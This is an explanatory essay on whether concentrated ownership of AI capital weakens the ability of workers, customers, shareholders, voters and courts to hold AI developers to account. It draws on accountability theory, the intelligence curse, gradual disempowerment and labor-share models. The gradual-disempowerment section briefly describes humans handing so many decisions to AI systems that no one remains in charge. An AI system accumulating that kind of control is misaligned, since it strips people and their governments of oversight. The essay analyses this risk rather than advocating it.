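# Concentrated ownership of AI capital and who can hold AI developers accountable

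## What it means to hold an AI developer to account

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. AI capital is the property that earns income from AI, including the models, the chips and data centers that run them, and the shares that give investors a claim on the profits. Several writers worry about what happens to everyone else if this property earns a growing part of all income while a few people control it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described a future in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) in which "ordinary citizens have no influence because they lack economic leverage". In his view, democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole.

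*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a related argument, comparing AI income to the oil income that lets some governments neglect their people. Kulveit and co-authors call their version gradual disempowerment. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, summarizes it as people losing their influence over the state once AI displaces them from most economic and social roles. All of these writers expect ordinary people to lose a means of holding powerful institutions accountable. Testing that claim requires knowing what accountability consists of.

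### An actor, a forum and consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens proposed this narrow definition, which an observer can check against the facts, because he thought the word had become too vague to be useful. In everyday politics it can mean openness, fairness or just good management.

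Scholars had disagreed about whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens included them because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. The sanction does not have to be imposed. Consequences can also be informal, such as damaging publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman who exposes mismanagement usually cannot punish it, but a parliament that reads the findings can put pressure on the minister.

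Bovens's definition excludes much of what passes for accountability. A developer that publishes a report on the dangers of its new model is being transparent, but it is not accountable if no particular body can question the report and a bad answer has no consequences. Consulting the public before a launch does not qualify either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Control is a broader idea than accountability. A law that limits in advance what a company may sell controls the company, but the company is accountable only when somebody can make it explain what it did.

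Judging a developer's conduct also requires standards, so *LAAF* (2026), an accountability scheme for applications built on language models, lists them as a separate element. Forums often disagree about which standards to apply. If a developer delays a model for safety reasons, an investor may judge the delay by the lost sales and a regulator by the harm avoided. Bovens called this the problem of many eyes. An organization that answers to several forums will face several sets of criteria, and satisfying one forum can mean disappointing another.

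Bovens was writing about European public bodies, where voters lend power to a parliament, the parliament to ministers, and the ministers to officials, so each body can be held to account by whoever gave it power. An AI developer has a chain like that only with its investors. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) nonetheless applies his scheme to AI, with developers among the actors, fines as consequences, and courts, supervisors and auditors as forums. Under the criteria in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), people harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always belong in the forum, which would include people who never bought anything from the company. These criteria identify who deserves an answer but don't establish whether they can get one.

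There is also some doubt about who the actor is. Many people contribute to a model, and outsiders can rarely tell who decided what, which Bovens called the problem of many hands. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as actors in society in their own right, alongside people, states and enterprises. One reason it gives is that corporate law does not make clear who is responsible when an AI system in effect makes the decisions. For questions about ownership, the company is the more useful actor because it has owners, pays taxes and can lose a lawsuit. Bovens's scheme also allows a forum to start with the person at the top, which makes sense when that person can outvote everyone else.

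### Five forums

Workers can withhold their labor by striking, refusing a project or resigning. Their claim to an explanation is mostly informal. Managers answer hard questions at staff meetings because they want people to stay, and they have less reason to answer workers they could easily replace.

Customers supply revenue, and they range from a person with a monthly subscription to a bank or ministry with a large contract. A big buyer can write a right to inspect into its contract, while a subscriber can only cancel and a user of a free service has no payment to withhold.

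Shareholders supply capital and, if their shares carry votes, help choose the directors. They can decline to buy new shares, vote against a director or place a resolution on the annual meeting ballot, though such resolutions are usually advisory. Selling shares to another investor takes no money out of the company, so it hurts the company mainly by lowering the price at which it can sell new shares.

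Voters hold AI developers to account through governments. They cannot dismiss a chief executive, but they can help replace the legislators who write laws, set taxes and summon executives to testify. This works only if the company answers to the government and the government answers to the voters. A government that fears a developer will leave the country, or wants its products for the army, may ask it few questions even when voters are angry.

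Courts can award damages and order a company to stop what it is doing. Bovens regarded legal accountability as the least ambiguous kind, because detailed legal standards guide the judgement. But a court can act only after someone with the money and the legal right to sue brings a case.

Journalists and independent testers do much of the questioning of AI developers. They can impose few penalties beyond bad publicity, so their work has an effect mostly when workers, customers, shareholders, governments or courts act on it.

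Workers, customers and investors have power over an AI company only while it wants something they can withhold, whereas governments and courts can impose things on it against its will. A judge's order binds even a company with no employees. So if AI makes people less necessary, workers should lose power first and courts last. Courts would lose it only indirectly, after governments stopped depending on their citizens, citizens lost influence over governments, and governments stopped enforcing judgements against the companies that fund them.

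### Power, bargaining, exit and voice

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the link between need and power an exact form. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties and is never simply a trait of one of them. He wrote the idea as an equation:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide and falls as it becomes easier for B to get the same thing elsewhere.

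If an AI model can write the same code as a company's programmers, the company depends less on them and they lose power over it, even if it wants code as much as ever. The programmers also depend on the company, and if AI has made comparable jobs scarce, they depend on it more, which gives the company more power over them. Emerson measured one side's advantage as the difference between the two powers, so both changes could increase the company's advantage.

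Emerson also listed the ways a weaker party can restore the balance. It can learn to want less, find another source for what it wants, or make the stronger party value it more. It can also cut off the stronger party's alternatives, which Emerson associated with forming coalitions. A union does this when it signs up the people an employer might otherwise hire as replacements. It cannot sign up software, so it would need a contract or a law that limits the employer's use of AI in place of workers.

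Some vocabulary from economics fits onto this scheme:

- **Bargaining power** is the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold something the other side needs. Electricians have it in the weeks before a data center is due to open.
- An **outside option** is what a party gets if the talks fail. For an AI researcher, it might be the salary that a rival company has offered.
- **Exit** means leaving, as when a customer cancels a subscription.
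- **Voice** means complaining from within, as when employees send management a letter of protest.

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman introduced exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up) as a pair. Exit shows a company that something is wrong, while voice can also show it what. The two can interfere with each other. If the employees most troubled by a developer's conduct all resign, the company loses the people most likely to object to its next decision. But exit can also prompt voice, as it did in East Germany in 1989, when the departure of so many citizens helped spur those who stayed to protest.

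Bargaining power can supply the consequences in Bovens's definition of accountability, but it does not ensure that a company explains its conduct. Workers can win a raise by threatening to strike without the company explaining anything. Without bargaining power, workers may still ask questions and get answers, but they may have no way to impose consequences if the answers are inadequate.

### Income from capital, and three kinds of concentration

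The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) divides the income that US households receive from the market mainly into labor income, business income and capital income. Capital income is what people receive for owning things, such as a dividend on shares in a chip maker. The office's more detailed definition also lists interest, rental income and corporate income taxes, which it assumes the owners of capital bear. Gains on shares count as market income only when the owner sells, so a founder who keeps all her shares while they double in value becomes much richer but has no additional income by this measure.

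The labor share is the part of economic output that workers receive as compensation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the U.S. labor share* calculates it by dividing compensation by output over the same period, so if a country produces $100 of output and pays workers $60 in wages and benefits, its labor share is 60%. Only part of the remaining 40% goes to capital, as DiSalvo and York explain in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a think tank. Some of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment, some goes to the government in taxes, and some is the income of self-employed people, which is partly pay for their work. A country that fills AI data centers with short-lived chips might therefore see its labor share of gross output fall because of replacement costs, even if owners of capital gained nothing.

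In economics, rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. If the owner of a data center would keep it running for $10 million a year, and a shortage of computing power lets the owner collect $15 million, the extra $5 million is rent. Capital income need not include rent, since competition between developers may push prices down until owners earn only an ordinary return. The distinction matters for the comparison with oil states because their governments are funded by rents.

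"Concentration" can refer to income, share ownership or voting control, and people often switch between these meanings. An imaginary developer with 100 shares shows how the three can differ.

Suppose a company's founder holds 10 of its 100 shares, with ten votes each, and pension funds hold the other 90, with one vote each. The founder controls the company with 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%, but nine-tenths of any dividend goes to the pension funds and through them to many retirees. If the pension funds' shares carried no votes, the founder would have complete control and the retirees' income would not change. In both cases, voting control is concentrated while the income and other benefits of ownership are widely spread. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls it through shares that carry extra votes.

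One investor could hold 90 of a company's 100 shares, all without votes, while ten small savers hold one voting share each. If the company pays no dividend and the investor sells nothing, ownership is very concentrated, but the investor cannot elect any directors and receives no income from the shares. Alternatively, 100 savers could hold one voting share each and approve a pay plan that gives five star researchers nearly all of the surplus as bonuses. Labor income is then concentrated, although ownership and votes are not.

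A remedy for one kind of concentration may therefore do nothing about another. A government could tax the first company's profits heavily and send every citizen a check. Citizens would receive more of the returns on AI, but the founder would still decide what the company builds.

### The claim in four premises

The argument that concentrated AI capital weakens accountability can be written as follows:

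1. AI moves income from labor to capital.
2. A few people own that capital, or control it.
3. Those people therefore need others less, above all as workers.
4. People who are needed less can demand less.

If all four are true, workers, customers and voters lose some of their means of making AI developers answer to them.

The step to premise 3 is weaker than the word "therefore" implies, because a group's share of income does not measure how much others depend on it. If only a few technicians can keep a power station running, they have great leverage despite earning a tiny share of national income. Concentrated ownership also does not by itself make workers less necessary, since a company with a million small shareholders would have the same reason to replace its staff with cheaper software. Concentration matters because people who lose influence as workers might otherwise keep some as owners,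 if they own shares that carry votes. Even if a company needs fewer workers, it may need its customers as much as before.

The conclusion could also be partly true without premise 3. Amodei worries about wealth so concentrated that a small group in effect controls government policy. That could weaken voters' influence even if the economy still needed everyone's work.

National accounts and household income data provide evidence on premise 1, and company charters, securities filings and share ownership records provide evidence on premise 2. Premise 3 is the hardest to observe because no statistic measures how much one group needs another. Economic theory can predict when that need should fall, and histories of states that rely on resource income describe governments that could do without most of their citizens' taxes.

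Premise 4 has the most varied evidence. Cross-country studies look for a relationship between oil and democracy, and histories of individual countries can show whether it arose in the way the argument requires. Experiments can compare people who pay a tax with people who share in a windfall to see which group demands more of those in charge, but they mostly measure the will to make demands, not the power to have them met. Shareholder votes, workplace and customer campaigns, lawsuits and elections show what the forums can get from AI developers now. They provide a baseline for measuring a decline but cannot show on their own that one has begun.

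In an oil state, the government is the actor and its citizens are the forum. In the claim about AI, the actor is a company, and the government is one of the forums that should question it. Evidence from oil states therefore applies most directly to the link between voters and their government, and only if that government comes to depend on AI income as oil states depend on oil income. Applying it to the link between a company and its workers or customers is an analogy, and needs support from evidence about companies.

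## The argument that people lose leverage when they are no longer needed

Premises 3 and 4 connect being needed with having influence, an idea much older than AI. Political scientists have used it to explain why kings called parliaments and why wealthy elites gave workers the vote. Two works from 2025 apply it to AI.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* starts from two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money, as taxes or profits, and they can affect whether leaders stay in power, by voting or threatening revolt. A government that taxes wages collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads and reliable courts. Companies have a similar reason to please workers whose skills are scarce. Technology firms have done their employees' laundry, for example, because the perk might keep a programmer from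 joining a competitor.

Now suppose that AI can do the programmer's job for less. Drago and Laine expect companies to begin by hiring fewer junior staff, which saves money without firing anyone. Layoffs would then move up the hierarchy, perhaps during a recession, until a few executives directed many AI agents. Regulation, unions and inertia could slow this, but companies that delayed for long would have higher costs than their competitors.

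Governments would then lose revenue from taxes on wages and rely more on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use their models. In 2022, the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If the share from corporate taxes rose toward those levels, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. This is a loose test, because banks and supermarkets also pay corporate taxes, and the share could rise just because profits had soared, even if wages hadn't collapsed.

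Once a government no longer depends on its citizens' work, spending on them stops paying for itself. Drago and Laine use teachers as an example. Parents may always want a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from an educated workforce has less reason to fund the school, and parents without wages cannot fund it themselves. A job could therefore disappear even if no machine could do it satisfactorily.

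The argument is about incentives, and Drago and Laine accept that culture and law can counteract them for a long time. Their evidence that incentives usually prevail in the end is mostly historical, and includes the spread of rigid hierarchies in farming societies and of mass education in industrial ones. Those changes took generations, so they do not show that a democracy would neglect its citizens before it could pass laws to protect them.

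### Gradual disempowerment and the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at what states need people for. Citizens influence a government openly by voting, but they also have influence because it could not function without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook, since no state has ever managed without people.

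A state that depends on skilled workers for tax revenue has to maintain conditions in which they can be productive. It also depends on its police and army. It cannot treat soldiers' families too badly, because soldiers can overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. An individual soldier can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. People also write, interpret and enforce the law, which leaves room for judgement and helps citizens understand the rules well enough to contest them.

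AI could weaken all of these sources of leverage. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, automated weapons and surveillance could replace soldiers who might refuse orders, and AI systems could draft laws that citizens cannot follow without AI help. Governments could cause this without planning to disempower anyone, since they might adopt AI to keep up with rival states, cut administrative costs, or replace officials who take bribes and build power bases of their own.

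Elections could continue throughout. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still make decisions in name but rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, and even about what the law is. As citizens contributed less, the state would also lose less by rolling back their rights. In the worst case, it would come to see its population as a nuisance or a threat.

The two accounts differ on who ends up with power. Drago and Laine worry mainly about the states, companies and wealthy individuals that control AI. Kulveit and colleagues think these owners might lose control too, by handing so many decisions to AI systems that no human is really in charge. The claim about AI developers depends only on the milder outcome, in which the owners keep control and other people lose their influence over them.

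Neither work measures how much of a government's responsiveness comes from elections and how much from needing people's labor. If it comes mostly from elections, a government could stay responsive to citizens whose labor it no longer needs. If elections contribute little, no longer being needed could be very damaging to citizens even with the constitution intact.

### Why rulers bargain with taxpayers

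*A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) formalizes the idea that governments listen to those who fund them. In the model, a government needs revenue and citizens own wealth it could tax. If citizens can move that wealth out of reach, the government may collect more by offering them a say over policy than by simply demanding payment. The rise of parliaments in Western Europe inspired the model.

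People may get better terms the more easily they can move what they own. A merchant can take gold and ships to another port, but a farmer cannot move a field. In Bates and Lien's model, this difference lets particular groups gain control over public policy, so they thought the model offered insight into the limits of democracy as well as its origins.

Applied to AI, the model implies that AI companies would gain influence as workers lost it. If a government's revenue came mostly from these companies, it would have to bargain with them, and they could get especially good terms if they could threaten to leave. A finished data center is impractical to move, but the company that owns it can build the next one abroad, and can move its headquarters or patents even more easily.

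The history behind the model is in dispute. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argued that representation emerged where rulers were strong enough to impose it, not where they were so weak that they had to bargain. In thirteenth-century England, the king ordered towns and counties to send representatives who could commit their communities to decisions made at the center. Nobles faced penalties for staying away from Parliament without permission. Because the crown could already tax nobles effectively, they had a reason to organize and limit what it took.

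In France, social groups were independent enough to bargain hard over taxes. They resisted the king's demands, and representation never became the organizing principle of government. Boucoyannis also notes that regimes with institutionalized consent collected more tax per person, which is odd if their parliaments began as a way to limit taxation.

If Boucoyannis is right, a government's ability to tax AI developers may matter more than whether it needs its citizens' money. Developers that could not escape taxation would have a reason to support a legislature that could restrain the government. This is only modestly reassuring for everyone else, since medieval nobles wanted limits on the crown mainly for their own sake. Boucoyannis also allows that bargaining may have mattered later, when existing rights spread to more people. Ordinary citizens gained most of their influence in that period.

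### The threat of revolt

People with nothing to tax can still cause unrest. In *Our Argument*, the second chapter of their book on democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) distinguish legal power, which political institutions assign, from de facto power, which comes from what a group can do by force. In a country without democracy, the elite holds all the legal power, but citizens outnumber it and can occasionally organize well enough to threaten a revolution.

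Such moments rarely last, which makes it hard for the two sides to reach an agreement:

1. Citizens organize, and the elite fears a revolution.
2. The elite offers to share some of its wealth, now and in the future.
3. Citizens doubt the offer, because the elite could withdraw it once the crowds have gone home.
4. The elite extends the vote, so that future policy no longer depends on its promises.
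5. Citizens accept, because a revolution would destroy much of the wealth they hope to share.

Earl Grey, the British prime minister who presented an electoral reform to Parliament in 1831, opposed universal suffrage and said the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

Acemoglu and Robinson had earlier used the theory in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) to explain why most Western countries widened the vote in the nineteenth century. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites supporting evidence from Aidt and Jensen, who found that extensions of the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938 followed signs of a revolutionary threat.

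*Crisis without Collapse* acknowledges that the simplest version of the theory rules out revolutions, so it cannot explain the ones that happened. In this version, the elite always concedes exactly enough to make revolt not worthwhile. A later version by the same two economists allows for upheaval when citizens have a brief opportunity, typically in a recession, and the elite cannot make promises that citizens believe.

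People's power to revolt does not depend on their being economically useful. Unemployed people can revolt as well as employed people can, and may have more time to do so. Automating people's jobs would therefore leave the threat of revolt in place unless AI also made revolts easier to defeat.

The theory also addresses whether democracy would survive after the threat that led to it had faded. Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracies to persist because overthrowing one is costly, the parties and unions that grow up under it have a stake in defending it, and the majority may gain more control over the army. AI could shrink the unions and change who controls the army, but a coup would still be risky for those who tried it.

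### A bargaining example

Automation can reduce a group's leverage even if its members are as skilled as ever. Suppose an AI developer earns 100 if a group of workers cooperates and 40 if they don't, and the workers can earn 10 elsewhere. An agreement then creates a surplus of 100 − 40 − 10 = 50. If the two sides split it equally, each gets 25 more than it would have without an agreement, so the workers get 35 and the developer gets 65.

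Automation then raises the developer's fallback, its earnings without the workers, to 80. The surplus falls to 10 and the workers get 15. Losing them would now cost the developer 20 in earnings, down from 60.

If V is what the two sides earn together, d is the developer's fallback and w is the workers' outside option, the workers get:

w + (V − d − w)/2 = (V + w − d)/2

The formula makes it easy to try other cases.

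| Case | Earned together | Developer's fallback | Workers' outside option | Surplus | Workers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 35 |
| AI can replace most of the workers' output | 100 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| AI also eliminates their other job prospects | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| AI raises the fallback but doubles joint earnings | 200 | 80 | 10 | 110 | 65 |

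When workers lose their other prospects, the surplus from an agreement grows but their income falls, because they have more to lose if negotiations fail. As the last case shows, workers gain leverage if AI raises what people and machines earn together by more than it raises what machines earn alone. The argument therefore holds only if AI is mainly a substitute for people. A developer's rising profits do not indicate whether workers have lost leverage, since profits rise in all three cases after automation.

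Workers can ask for oversight as well as money. Suppose they want a committee that can inspect the developer's safety tests and delay a launch, and the developer expects this to cost it 12. Before automation, a package worth 35 could include the committee and 23 in pay. After automation, a package worth 15 would leave only 3 in pay. Workers who could earn 10 elsewhere would have to value oversight enough to give up 7 in pay for it.

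The example treats the workers as a single party. If only one engineer threatens to quit, the developer can probably earn almost as much without her, so individual workers may have little leverage even before automation. The example also assumes an equal split for convenience, but a developer with large cash reserves could hold out longer than workers with rent to pay, and might get more than half.

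### From governments to companies

The comparison with oil states is about governments, not companies. The bargaining example applies directly to a developer's workers and could apply to its customers, but voters influence a developer mainly through the government. The argument therefore applies to voters only if something would lead a government to be lenient with a company that they want it to restrain.

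In 1977, the political scientist Charles Lindblom described what he called the privileged position of business. In a market economy, private companies decide how much to invest and whom to hire. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it usually cannot order it to build a factory, and voters may blame politicians if jobs disappear. Officials therefore have a reason to keep investors content even without lobbying. This influence is called the structural power of business. Hans Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates it with Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a large factory.

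If AI companies supplied much of a country's investment and tax revenue, its government would have a similar reason to be careful with them. A data center needs few staff once it is running, so politicians would have fewer local jobs to protect than in Tesla's case, but losing the tax revenue could still hurt.

Governments may be able to escape much of this pressure by designing taxes well. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to examine the claim that every capitalist government must protect the owners of productive wealth. They found that once suitable taxes and transfers are in place, wage earners and owners can divide consumption in almost any way and private investment will continue. But the same policies reduce investment before they take effect if owners expect them.

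An invented example shows how both results can hold. A developer spends 100 on chips this year, earns 110 from them next year, and then throws them away, for a return of 10%. Under a 50% tax on profits that lets companies deduct all their investment immediately, the deduction saves the developer 50 in tax on its other profits, so the chips cost it 50 after tax. Next year it keeps 55 of the 110, and its return is still 10%. The government gives up 50 this year and collects 55 next year.

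If the tax doesn't start until next year, the developer gets no deduction now. It pays the full 100 for the chips and keeps 55, losing 45. It would do better to pay its shareholders a dividend now and postpone the purchase.

A government is therefore most vulnerable between announcing such a tax and introducing it, when developers can truthfully warn that investment will fall. *Position* argues for passing AI taxes early because governments may later lose the incentive to pass them. Acting quickly would help with both problems, but it would not stop companies from moving. The tax in the example takes half of any rent above an ordinary return, so a developer that could earn the same rent in an untaxed country would still have a reason to move there.

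These results also concern who receives the returns on AI, not who controls the companies. A developer might accept a tax if its investments stayed profitable, but still threaten to leave over a law that lets inspectors delay its launches, because no tax deduction makes up for the loss of control.

### Taxing or owning AI capital

A shift of income from labor to capital would not necessarily leave most people poor. Governments could tax AI capital, or own some of it, and spend the proceeds on their citizens. Governments can enforce tax payments, so they would not have to rely on companies' generosity. Drago and Laine accept that Norway has shared its oil wealth well, but attribute this to the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil. They also worry that a country that taxed AI companies to pay for a basic income would fall behind countries that did not.

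Kulveit and colleagues see a different danger, that distributing income from AI would reverse the state's dependence on the citizens who fund it. Citizens would depend on the state instead, and officials would gain leverage over anyone who needs the next payment. Redistribution would ease the economic problem but make it more important for citizens to keep control of the government.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that governments could tax AI services and pay rebates, but it also looks for a way to give people leverage like the power workers now have to withhold their labor. A rebate alone would not provide that leverage, because if the government cut the payment, recipients would have no labor to withhold and would have to rely on votes, courts or protest.

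### Competition, customers and courts

AI may not be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. Drago and Laine themselves expect several rival AI powers. They think progress will be too gradual for the first company with self-improving AI to gain an unbeatable lead.

Competition weakens the case that AI developers will collect large rents and dominate governments. Customers could switch to another developer, and a developer's threat to leave the country is less alarming if a rival would take over its business. But competition does little to protect people whose leverage comes from their work. Ten developers that can all replace programmers need them no more than one would, and pressure to cut prices might make them automate faster.

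A company without workers still needs somebody to buy its products. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US GDP, so companies would destroy much of their own market if they made households poor. Drago and Laine reply that companies could sell to each other, to governments and to wealthy owners with expensive ambitions, such as colonizing Mars. Such an economy is possible in principle, but the state and the rich would have to spend enormously more to replace what ordinary households buy now.

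Government payments could keep households buying, but households would keep only some power over individual developers and little over business as a whole. Suppose all companies together pay 100 in tax, the government gives the money to households, and the households spend it on the companies' products. The companies get their 100 back but have given away the products, so as a group they would be better off without the tax, even though they would lose the sales. A single company cannot abolish the tax alone, so it still wants to win customers from its competitors, and a boycott could still hurt it.

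Owners also need courts, because shares and voting rights are legal claims that are worth little if nobody enforces them. A founder who controls a developer through extra votes depends on judges and police to uphold that control. A government could therefore demand a lot from owners in return for protecting their property. This is a serious objection, since even the richest AI company would have trouble replacing a legal system. But owners who need a government may not need the public, so their dependence helps citizens only if citizens can influence what the government demands.

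### Whether votes depend on usefulness

Voting is a legal right that people keep when they stop working. Retired people vote, and politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions even though most pensioners do no paid work. If people had political influence only while the economy needed them, pensioners would have much less of it than they do.

Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners live among workers who fund the state and who have their own reason to defend pensions, since they expect to retire one day. The example of pensioners shows that some voters can keep political leverage without being economically useful. It does not show that a whole electorate could, because there has never been a large democracy in which almost every voter was economically unnecessary.

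Votes could also lose much of their value even if everyone kept them. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval for its policies and can pay to change what people want. Because the elite is uncertain about the future, it often benefits from keeping the public divided, and cheaper persuasion through AI lets it create that division faster. The result is less clear with two competing elites, because each may prefer a more united public if that makes it harder for the other to win people over later. The model shows how manipulation could benefit an elite, but not that real voters would be so easy to persuade.

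People in rich democracies can vote, which is the best reason to doubt that they will soon lose leverage as they become less needed. Elections already exist, do not require voters to have jobs, and would be risky to dismantle. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more persuasive over a longer period, in which governments gradually stop needing voters and have more opportunities to ignore or manipulate them.

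### Cheaper repression

AI might also weaken citizens without taking anyone's job. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Robinson and Acemoglu, 2005) argues that elites create democracy when citizens threaten revolution, don't believe promises of concessions, and are too hard to repress. If AI surveillance could identify organizers before a crowd gathered, and armed drones carried out orders that soldiers might refuse, repression would be easier and an elite would have less reason to share power.

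Drago and Laine give an ancient example of weapons changing who holds power. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so small groups of chariot-riding warriors dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm many ordinary soldiers, and power became less concentrated. AI weapons could concentrate power if only a few states and companies can build or operate them, or spread it if they become cheap and widely available. Drago and Laine expect even cheap drones to favor the state over an uprising, and they think autocracies with AI that replaces workers will suffer the intelligence curse.

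In a democracy, the effect of automating an army would depend on who could give orders to the machines. An automated army that reliably followed the law would be less useful to a general planning a coup, but one that reliably followed the president would be more dangerous, because there would be no soldiers to refuse an illegal order. Legislatures would need to decide how such forces are controlled before automating them, while people in the armed forces could still object.

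AI developers have no armies, so if AI made repression easier, they would benefit mainly through governments. Protesters would find it harder to force a government to act against a company whose models the government used for surveillance and defense.

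## Whether income is moving from workers to the owners of AI

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received the smallest share of business output since official records began in 1947. That fits the first premise, that AI moves income from labor to capital, but the share had already fallen considerably before many companies used AI. How much further AI could lower it depends mainly on how easily machines can replace people.

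### When capital becomes abundant

Building more data centers does not automatically increase the share of a country's income that goes to their owners. As computing power becomes plentiful, its price tends to fall relative to wages. Owners gain relative to workers only if that relative price falls proportionally less than capital per worker grows.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily capital can replace labor. When wages rise 1% relative to the cost of capital, businesses use about 2% more capital per worker if the elasticity is 2, and about 0.5% more if it is 0.5.

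In the standard model, with competitive markets and a constant elasticity σ, the ratio of capital's income to labor's income changes like this when capital per worker grows by a factor of g:

new ratio = old ratio × g^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose labor starts with 60% of income and capital with 40%, so the ratio of capital's share to labor's is 0.67, and then capital per worker quadruples. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2, the exponent on capital per worker is 1/2, so the ratio doubles to 1.33 and labor's share falls to about 43%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.17 and labor's share rises to about 86%.

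| Elasticity | Labor share afterwards | Change in output per worker | Change in wages | Change in return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | +43% | +104% | −87% |
| 1 | 60% | +74% | +74% | −56% |
| 2 | 43% | +96% | +40% | −30% |

Wages rise in every row, even where labor's share of income falls. The scenario in the first row is unlikely to happen in full, because investors would probably stop building long before their return fell by 87%.

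Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, note that many studies put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor between 0.5 and 1.5. Their own estimates are 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries combined. At either estimate, more conventional capital would raise labor's share of income.

But those estimates come from decades when capital was mostly buildings, vehicles and machines that needed operators. AI could raise the elasticity or take over tasks that only people used to do. If the elasticity is 1, labor's share of income in this model equals its share of tasks. Machines that took over a sixth of workers' tasks would then cut labor's share from 60% to 50%, even if the country had no more capital than before.

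### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo worked out what would happen if machines could eventually do everything. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

The model has two main assumptions. The first is that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means that computers could do any kind of work, including physical work by controlling machines, given enough computing power (compute). The second is that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

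Some people would prefer a human therapist or doctor, but Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, and that few parents would refuse a sick child the best diagnosis because a machine made it. This argument is more convincing for medicine than for sport, where people pay to watch other people compete.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from work that the economy could grow without. Producing energy and food is bottleneck work, while hospitality and the arts are not. He shows that AI eventually does at least some of every type of bottleneck work. If only people did one type, the amount they could do would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and growth would stall. Some of the other work might still be done only by people, but their wages could not exceed the cost of doing it with compute.

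If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Labor's share of income is H/(Q + H), where Q is the supply of compute and H is the compute needed to replace all human work. If H is 100, labor receives half of all income when Q is 100, a tenth when Q is 900, and a hundredth when Q is 9,900. Workers' pay is the same in all three cases because each unit of compute they save is still worth A, the output from one unit of compute.

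Workers as a group would also earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Restrepo reasons that some of them could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If an efficient economy employs them elsewhere, their work there must be worth at least as much.

This guarantee depends on competitive markets, and it covers total wages, not each person's. It can fail if land or energy is scarce, because people in the AI-free zone would have to outbid AI companies for these resources. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand their supply. The transition could still hurt individual workers. If compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and workers can move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and new algorithms are the constraint, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task she was needed for.

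The model does not predict when any of this would happen, but based on its numbers, labor's share might not fall much for a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^16 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. By those estimates, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computing power of all existing computers. Labor's share could fall much sooner if AI needs far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

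Restrepo's result also suggests that strikes would give workers less leverage. In the model's long run, a strike by any group of workers whose jobs AI can do would reduce output by no more than their wages, because compute could do the same work at the same cost. If labor received 1% of income, a strike by all workers would reduce output by 1%.

### Falling shares and rising wages

Autor and Kausik argue that a falling labor share does not necessarily lower pay, because an hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by labor's share. If output per hour is $100 and labor's share is 60%, the wage is $60. If automation cuts the share to 55% but raises output per hour to $120, the wage rises to $66.

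One paper proves that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Above that level, automation that reduces the share raises average wages. Using US data from 1954 to 2019 and shorter series for eleven other countries, the paper estimates that the labor share was above that level in all twelve. In the United States, a 1% fall in the share, such as from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by about 2.4%. The paper attributes about 16% of US real wage growth over the period to the falling share.

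These estimates are less certain than the basic point because the formula behind them includes the logarithm of capital per hour worked. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the estimated effect and could reverse its sign.

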